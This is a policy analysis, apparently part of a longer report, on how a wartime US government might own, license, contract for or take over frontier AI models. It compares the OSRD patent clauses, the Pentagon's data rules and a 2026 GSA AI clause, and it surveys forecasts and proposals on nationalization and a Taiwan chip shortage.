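Since the war, American patent policy has moved toward the long form, under which the contractor owned its inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofit organizations and small businesses keep title to inventions they make with federal money. President Reagan extended this policy to large companies in a 1983 memorandum, which an executive order reinforced in 1987. The contractor must report each invention, and the government gets a free, irrevocable license for all its own uses, including the civilian ones that the long form left out. The government can also require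 the owner to license other companies in a few situations, such as when the owner does nothing to bring the invention into use. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, the Pentagon's 2026 rewrite of its patent and data rules, still refers to a standard clause titled "Patent Rights—Ownership by the Contractor".

The Pentagon has separate rules for technical data and software. The company normally keeps ownership, and the government's freedom to use and share its copy depends on who paid for development.

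| Who paid | What the government may normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use, change and release the material for any purpose |
| Both | Use it, and let other companies use it, for government purposes; after five years, for any purpose |
| The company alone | Use it internally, with tight limits on copying it or showing it to others |

When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally accepts the same license as other customers, unless that license conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the Pentagon's needs. That license would probably be the starting point for a model already on sale. Lawyers might still argue about whether a model's weights count as software, because the Pentagon's definition centers on programs and code and excludes databases. Weights are learned numbers stored in a file, and they resemble both in some ways.

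Other transaction agreements are exempt from Bayh-Dole and from the standard data rules, so the government and a lab can agree on almost any division of rights. An official could revive either OSRD clause most easily in one of these agreements, but a lab could also use them to insist on better terms than the defaults.

### The GSA clause of 2026

The nearest thing to a government-wide clause on owning AI models comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies. Under the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), a company would have kept its base model. The government would have owned the data it put into the model, the model's outputs and any "custom development", including versions the company had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) for the government.

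The draft went much further on use. The government would have received a license for "any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted, and the system would have been barred from refusing requests on the basis of the company's own policies. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, put this under the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden". But the draft also said that companies would not have to retrain their models or alter the weights. A lab could have dropped its written restrictions and switched off any separate filters, but it is hard to see how both provisions could have applied to a model that had learned to refuse during training.

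GSA softened its proposed clause in June. The second draft removed the ban on refusals, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and narrowed the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but still wanted the government to own less of the data and intellectual property (PSC, 2026).

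GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data will go into or come out of that model. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government owns its data and the custom developments made for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. The contractor cannot train models on the government's data without express permission.

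GSA's final clause gave companies more protection for what they learn on the job. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the June draft would have given the government any rights in improvements derived from its data. The final clause exempts "general capability gains" that do not incorporate, derive from or reveal that data. It also confirms that contractors keep their existing models, technical methods and know-how, even if they improve them during the work. But the clause still overrides a company's commercial terms. Mondaq's list of changes since June does not mention a return of the ban on refusals.

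The clause may not last in this form. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as a deviation from GSA's existing regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause also covers only GSA's procurements, and the Pentagon made its 2025 awards to the labs under its own authority, so a wartime contract could leave it out.

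### A $5 billion model and a $200 million contract

In a hypothetical case, a lab has spent $5 billion of its own money on a model that it sells to the public. The government pays the lab $200 million to fine-tune a version on secret documents for use on classified networks. During that work, the lab's engineers discover a better training method.

The two OSRD clauses, read literally, would cover the new method but not the weights. The table therefore assumes that the government's lawyers have rewritten both clauses so that "invention" includes any weights the lab produces under the contract.

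| | Long form | Short form | Defense defaults today | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Lab owns them | Lab owns them | Lab owns them; government uses them under license | Lab owns them; government uses them under license |
| New weights | Lab owns them; government has a free license for defense | Government decides who owns them | Lab owns them; government's rights depend on whether the version counts as commercial | Government owns the custom part; lab keeps its earlier work |
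| New training method | Lab can patent it; government has a free license for defense | Government decides who owns it | Lab can patent it; government has a free license for all its uses | Lab keeps it if it is a general improvement that reveals no government data |
| Outputs | Not covered, except for the lab's final report | Not covered, except for the lab's final report | Usually the customer's, under the lab's commercial terms | Government owns them |

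Base and new weights are harder to separate than the table makes them look. Fine-tuning can slightly change most of the numbers in the model, so the classified version would contain nearly everything the lab had spent $5 billion to learn. If the government took title to that file under the short form, it would have a complete working model for less than 4 percent of the total cost. The lab would have the same objection as the radio firms that refused the NDRC's first clause.

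The lab could reduce this problem by leaving the base weights unchanged and putting the new learning into an adapter, a much smaller file that modifies the model as it runs. The government could then own the adapter and license the base model. But the adapter would be useless without the base model, so the government would still need the lab's permission to run it after the contract ended. The contract could require the lab to give that permission, much as the OSRD reserved the power to make the synthetic penicillin firms license one another.

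The long form would suit the lab better, but it would also let the government patent whatever the contractor did not, which would be a problem for the training method. A radio company that wanted patents anyway lost little under this rule. A lab that wanted to keep its method secret would have to patent it or risk the government doing so. The Patent Office would probably keep the application secret during the war, but rivals could read about the method once the secrecy order ended.

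Under the present defense rules, much would depend on whether the classified version was still a commercial product. Under federal procurement rules, a product can remain commercial after "minor" modifications, and their value and size relative to the whole product are factors in deciding what is minor. The lab could point out that the government had paid for less than 4 percent of the work. The government could reply that a model trained on secret documents to plan military operations was a different product. If the government won, the classified version might count as developed with mixed funding, and the government could normally share it with anyone after five years. The model would be badly out of date by then, so the greater risk to the lab would be in the first five years, when the government could give the weights to a competitor working on a government contract.

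The GSA clause would give the government the strongest claim to the new weights, but not necessarily lasting use of them. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the lab would have to reserve the custom version for the government and delete it when the contract ended, including the fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer said otherwise. This would stop the lab from selling what the public had paid for, but an agency that wanted to keep running the model would need to arrange that before the contract closed.

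### If the government supplies the computers

If the lab instead trained the classified version on the government's own computers, the OSRD's practice would favor government title to the new weights, because the agency used the short form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training.

The reasons for using the short form at MIT apply here too. A lab could hardly claim that it would have trained a model on secret documents, using the government's chips, as part of its ordinary business. And if the Pentagon wanted several labs to build on a model trained at public expense, it would not want one of them to be able to shut out the others.

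However, MIT relied on a British invention and other institutions' scientists, whereas the lab in the example still provides the engineers and the $5 billion model. The practice therefore supports a government claim to the new weights but not to the base model. If the government provided a data center for the lab to train a new model from scratch, the case for public ownership would be much stronger, although the lab could still ask to keep the methods it brought.

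Ownership of the equipment matters less under current law. Under Bayh-Dole, a contractor can normally keep its inventions even if it made them on a government machine. In an exception that resembles the OSRD's practice, the Department of Energy can keep title where a contractor operates a government-owned plant used mainly for nuclear weapons or naval reactors. Under the Pentagon's data rules, rights depend on who paid for the development, and a lab might argue that lending it chips was not the same as paying. A careful contract would state how to count the value of the compute.

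Whoever owns the computers has physical possession of the weights. If a lab left a government data center, a working copy of the model would remain there, just as the reactors at Hanford would have remained if DuPont had left. The lab might have legal grounds to demand that the government delete the copy, but it could not shut the model off itself.

### What would a defense license cover?

Under a long-form license, the Army could order a radar component from any manufacturer without paying a royalty. It is much less clear what a license for "military, naval and national defense purposes" would let the government do with a model.

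It might mean only that the lab had to answer the military's requests on computers it controlled. The lab could then keep its weights secret, improve the model continually and watch for misuse, but it could also change or withdraw a model that the armed forces depended on. The GSA clause offers some protection. According to Legal 500, a contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If the model's developer is retiring it, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of hearing from the developer, and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. These terms would suit an office that uses a model to summarize documents, but a command in the middle of a campaign might need stronger guarantees.

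With its own copy of the weights, the government could keep running the model whatever happened to the lab, including a cyberattack on its data centers. But the lab could no longer see how the military was using the model, and it would rely on the government to protect its most valuable secret. The copy would also become outdated quickly without updates. A license that let the government pass the weights to other contractors would be the closest equivalent to the wartime right to have an invention made elsewhere, and the most dangerous for the lab. The long form kept rival manufacturers out of the owner's civilian market, but a rival lab could use what it learned from the weights in its own products, and the owner would struggle to prove it.

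Even if the government owned a copy of the model, that copy might refuse to do what officials wanted. A right to modify the model would let officials or another contractor train the refusals away. They might also make the model less reliable without noticing, because most of the people able to judge such changes work for the labs. In the hypothetical contract, the right to modify could be worth more to the Pentagon than title to the new weights.

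There would also be arguments over which uses the license covers. In 1943 it was usually clear whether a radar set was for a bomber or an airliner, but the government could use the same AI model to plan an air strike, search Americans' messages for signs of espionage, or help the tax office answer letters. The Army's uranium contracts sometimes let companies keep the rights to their inventions outside atomic energy. A similar line would be harder to draw for a model, because almost anything the government does in a long war can count as national defense.

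### Why use may matter more than title

Legal title mainly determines who can sell an invention and who can stop others from using it, but under the 1918 patent rule an owner cannot keep an invention from the armed forces. A lab has more power than a patent owner because it can keep its weights on its own machines, write limits into its contracts and train the model to refuse requests. The government could own the new weights in the example and still be unable to use them as it wished. A license that included a copy, regular updates and the right to modify the model for any lawful purpose would give the military almost everything it needed, even if the lab owned the weights.

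Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this view, because the two sides argued mainly about what the military could do with Claude, not who owned it.

Labs have good reasons to want some control. They know more than their customers about where their models fail, and a limit based on unreliability may protect soldiers as well as civilians. A use can also be lawful mainly because nobody has thought to prohibit it. Legislators who allowed officials to collect certain records, for example, may not have expected a model to read all of them at once. And "lawful" is not always a clear standard when the customer is also the government that interprets the law. Labs also have to keep their researchers, some of whom might leave if they had no say over the most dangerous uses.

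The government's case rests on accountability and reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate an army, but the public did not choose the people who run AI companies. A lab could also use its veto badly, or for commercial reasons. Commanders need to know beforehand what a system will do, and they may not be able to wait while a company decides whether an operation meets its policy. These arguments are strong against a restriction that a lab could reinterpret during an operation, but weaker against a narrow, written limit that both sides accepted at the start. The military can plan around a known limit, as it does with the range of an aircraft.

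FedScoop reports that the adopted GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the company had fixed a performance problem. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed this power because AI tools can behave unexpectedly. But he thought the clause's requirement of "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor" for political reasons. A broad license for any lawful purpose would leave much more room, especially if it included the right to retrain the model.

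The long form is the better starting point for ownership in the hypothetical contract, because the lab paid for more than 96 percent of the model and the armed forces do not need to sell it. But the government would need an agreed list of uses rather than a general license for defense, along with updates and a copy it could keep running for the rest of the war. The right to modify the model is the hardest to settle in advance. The parties could let the government change its copy after consulting the lab, as long as the government took responsibility for the results, much as it protected DuPont from claims over plutonium. A lab that objected to particular uses on principle would probably not accept this, since money cannot compensate it for a use it thinks is wrong.

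## Would a wartime government contract with the labs or take them over?

A contract like this is useful only if the government chooses to negotiate one. In a war, it might instead order a lab to work for it or take the lab over. Some writers try to predict what the government would do, while others argue for what it should do, and the two are easy to confuse.

### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) contains the most systematic forecast. It reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants assumed that, by the end of 2035, an American developer had built a system that made AI research ten times faster. They estimated the chance that this had happened in a government-led project, meaning that the government decided when to start and stop training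 and acquired the finished model. Their average estimate was 34 percent, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent. They also gave separate estimates for five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs in a consortium | 14% |
| One lab does the work under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
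| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to do the work | 3% |

The participants thought the government would prefer the less coercive forms, partly because it would want to draw on talent from across the industry. But they were not forecasting for a war, and five of the eleven said that legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. The definition also leaves out what may be the most common wartime case, where the government acquires a model that a lab has already trained. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain, and discussion did little to reduce the participants' disagreement.

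Another forecast is soft nationalization, in which the government gains control of the labs through many separate measures without owning them. People who expect this say the government cares most about a few matters, such as cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China. They argue that it can control these without buying a company, and that taking ownership would mean fighting some of the largest corporations in the world.

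Events in 2026 partly fit this forecast. The government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, excluded the company from defense work and wrote new terms for buying AI. But control has not grown steadily, since a court struck down one of the government's measures against Anthropic and the September safety accord is voluntary. The forecast depends on officials staying fairly calm. If they came to believe a single model could decide a war, the difficulty of fighting a large corporation might no longer deter them.

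The government has also considered becoming a part-owner. In June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). When Time magazine later asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might." CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent, while Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks. Shares would not necessarily give the government control, and it can exert some control without them. It bought nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no board seat. It took two of Anthropic's models off the market without owning any of the company.

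Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a single national project. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He thought it might be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. According to the summary in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), he expected a shocking demonstration, attack or accident to alarm the national security agencies. The president would then consider measures that had seemed outrageous before, including nationalization.

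His deadline has not passed, so the prediction could still come true. He was right that Washington would become much more involved with the labs. But as of December 2026 the government has not brought them together in one project, and the Pentagon has deliberately spread its agreements among competing companies.

### What the proposals ask for

In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in Hamiltonian Journal, Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, proposes that Congress charter a National AGI Consortium modeled on Roosevelt's "Arsenal of Democracy." The companies would keep their property and hold a majority on the board. The consortium would coordinate electricity and computing, pay for shared research on safety and standards, and keep government purchasing competitive. It could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

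The case for a consortium is that companies cannot solve some of these problems alone. In some places, a data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and several authorities may have to approve the power lines. Pham also cites Sematech, a group of 14 semiconductor firms that shared its costs with the Pentagon from the late 1980s and gave up federal money once the industry had recovered. Pham's history is selective, though. Pham is right that Roosevelt did not seize General Motors, but Roosevelt's government seized dozens of other companies. A consortium that improves the power supply would also do little for a commander who needed a model next month.

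The economist Sebastien Laye prefers the 2020 vaccine program as a model. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he proposes that the government set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing and protect the labs from spies. He wrongly claims that the forecasting workshop showed a new Manhattan Project "was not feasible". The workshop's report names the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium, the kind of government-led project that participants thought most likely.

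Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewed over 100 specialists. They think the government may suddenly decide it needs such a project, and they want it to start building secure facilities now because some equipment takes years to arrive. They ask whether the government should own the labs or put them under contract, and do not treat nationalization as the obvious choice.

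The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (both 2026), that the government should own the labs. Some of the labs' own researchers say that AI could kill everyone, and the public cannot see inside the labs to check. Ackerman argues that the companies are building something far too dangerous for private owners, misleading investors about it, or both. He sees this as a question of who governs the country, so he thinks the owners should get no compensation.

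Ackerman's argument about secrecy is strong, because people outside the labs have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. His plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) is weaker, because the act no longer includes a power to requisition property and the companies' owners would have a constitutional right to compensation. Public ownership might also give more power to the security agencies, whose growing ties to the AI companies are one of his complaints.

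In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. He is responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company. Thierer calls shares and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, which differs from how the term is used above. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He would deal with the risks through general regulations and broad taxes.

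The OSRD often backed rival methods, which partly supports Thierer's view, and a wartime government would have the same reason to keep several labs working. But the OSRD also chose the problems its contractors worked on, so a government can direct much of the work while contractors compete.

### The reasons for moving uranium, applied to AI

Bush gave the uranium project to the Army mainly because the factories were too large for the OSRD and its contractors to build. Money on that scale is not yet a problem for the leading labs, and other companies build many of their data centers. Electricity and security are the harder problems. A lab's ordinary customers are unlikely to pay for a data center that could withstand a determined attack by a foreign government.

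A war could also cut off the labs' funding. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, about 80 percent of an earlier total of Anthropic's computing commitments, at least $518 billion, reportedly could not be canceled. If investors withdrew, a lab with such commitments could not easily cut its spending. A wave of abandoned data centers, or requests from the labs for federal loan guarantees, would suggest that they could no longer finance construction. Even then, the government could own the data centers and have the labs run them, as it owned the Hanford plant and had DuPont run it. The need for new data centers is a much stronger reason for the government to own them than to own the labs.

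The uranium project also needed scarce materials that other war programs wanted. AI chips are scarce now, but American companies still get them mainly by buying them. That would change if a war stopped new supplies, and the clearest sign of the change would be a formal presidential finding that chips were scarce and essential to defense. Military control would not guarantee the labs enough chips. Even under Army control, the uranium project had to compete with the rest of the Army for materials.

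The risk of espionage already gives the government some reason to intervene, and that risk would be greater in a war with China. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and they redacted parts of their report, so readers cannot check all of it. But they also cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

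A takeover might not prevent espionage. The Army's strict rules did not stop Soviet spies from getting information out of Los Alamos. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals. If the government removed them, it could lose many of the people whose work it wanted to protect. The government could first require better security by contract. If a lab met those requirements and foreign agents still stole its model weights, the case for moving the work to a government facility would be much stronger.

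Finally, the bomb had only one possible customer. Most of the labs' work has many, but their most advanced models may become more like the bomb. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a lab could not sell its best model to the public, the armed forces might become the model's main customer, and the government would have more reason to decide who could use it. One could check whether this is happening by watching how long the labs keep their best models off the market and who gets to use them in the meantime.

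### A war over Taiwan

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips first. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says Taiwan dominates production of the advanced logic chips that run AI. According to the data site Voronoi, American imports of Taiwanese-made AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, but Voronoi expects the United States to need years to become self-sufficient. Taiwan also does much of the packaging, which turns finished silicon into usable components, so new American chip factories alone would not be enough.

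If no new chips arrived, existing data centers would keep working but could not grow, so the government would have to get computing power from current users. Suppose American data centers have 100 units of compute and expect to add 50 over the next year, and the armed forces need 20. In peacetime the military could buy 20 of the new units, and everyone else would still have 130. Without new chips, the 20 would come out of the original 100, leaving everyone else with 80. A larger defense budget would only let the military outbid hospitals, banks or weapons makers for machines they were already using.

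This is why allocation would probably be the government's strongest tool. If Congress had kept the DPA in force, the president could try to reserve part of the existing compute for defense. Where a lab rents its computers, the government could send the order to the cloud company, possibly without the lab's agreement. It could also move capacity from one lab to another.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an extreme version of this. If the government claimed most of the necessary computers for its own project, it could in effect prevent private labs from training the most advanced models, without nationalizing them. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the DPA's wording appears to allow this, but notes that people dispute whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

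Allocation also has a practical limit. A data center cannot help the military plan supply routes without a suitable model, which someone has to supply and keep up to date. The government would therefore probably combine compulsory orders for compute with contracts for models.

The length of the war would matter too. In a war of a few weeks, there would be no time to organize a national project, and the armed forces would mostly use the models already on their networks. In a longer war, officials would have to choose between running current models on their computers and training better ones. Researchers who could get more out of the same chips would become more valuable, so they would have more bargaining power with the government.

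Published exercises help only a little with these questions. RAND, a research organization, ran a tabletop exercise on Taiwan's dominance in chips with federal officials and people from industries that rely on chips, but it produced no definitive results. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND exercise. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and a leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants often suggested investing in the company's progress or giving it access to classified data.

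In that scenario, the company wants the government's support, and there is no war over Taiwan or loss of chips. The scenario cannot show how officials would treat a company that refused to help, or how they would divide a fixed supply of compute. Any account of a Taiwan war therefore has to rely on reasoning from the chip trade and the law.

### A refusal, a walkout and a shortage of experts

The government could use contracts, compulsory orders or a takeover if a lab refused to help, its staff left, or officials did not understand the technology well enough to direct the work.

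| | Contract | Compulsory order | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab refuses | The government must offer better terms or use another lab | It can probably get existing services, but new training is legally doubtful | It could get the computers and perhaps the weights |
| Important staff leave | They may join another contractor | The lab may obey the order but do the work badly | The equipment stays, but more people may resign |
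| Officials lack expertise | The lab provides experts, but officials struggle to check its work | Officials must also know exactly what to order | Officials must also run the lab, or find someone who can |

One lab's refusal would matter less if the government could turn to competitors with similar models, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. In a Taiwan war, the government could also try to give those competitors some of the lab's compute. This would pressure the lab, but it could leave the country's best researchers without the machines they needed. A takeover would make more sense to officials if one lab had a capability that nobody else could reproduce in time.

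Labs might also refuse to go faster. Two participants in the 2025 workshop thought compulsion would be unnecessary because the companies already wanted to build very advanced AI. That reason is weaker now. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, and that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Both companies' leaders have called for shared limits on the industry, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that the government should be able to block training. But Trump has rejected slowing down, citing competition with China, and a government at war might want the labs to speed up.

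Competition between suppliers would not help the government much if all the leading labs thought the next model was too dangerous to train. The government could try to order one of them to train it, or take the lab over, but neither would make the model safer. If the lab was right about the danger, training the model might do more harm than going without it.

Resignations are harder to predict. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", but one resignation does not show what hundreds of people would do in a war. That would depend largely on where they could go. If the government took over one lab, its researchers could join a competitor that also worked for the armed forces, and the country would keep their skills. If it took over all the labs, unhappy staff would have fewer places to go, but the government would lose the competition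 it relied on when one lab refused. Workshop participants also worried that people might resign in protest, or even leave for a foreign competitor.

The shortage of experts is the clearest practical argument against a takeover. The Institute for Law & AI's report on how the government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis finds that most of them work outside government and that even the faster hiring methods usually take three to six months. A top-secret clearance can take more than a year. Much of the work would require clearances that only citizens can get, and conflict-of-interest rules make it hard to hire people who own shares in AI companies. RAND's players faced a related problem when they had to judge whether a company had really reached AGI.

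A contract would leave most technical decisions with people who already understood the system. The government would still need its own experts to check the work, but far fewer than it would need to run a lab. The Institute for Law & AI suggests keeping outside specialists on retainer, so they can start immediately in a crisis, and creating a reserve corps of people who already have clearances. Bush had recruited many of the physicists he needed before Pearl Harbor. A government that started looking for AI experts only after war began would have to rely heavily on the labs, whatever powers it had over them.

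For these reasons, a government fighting over Taiwan would probably contract with the labs that were willing to help and use compulsory orders to get enough compute. It would be most tempted to take over a lab that had a uniquely useful model, refused to supply it and could not be replaced before the war ended. But the government would also depend more on that lab's staff than on any other lab's.
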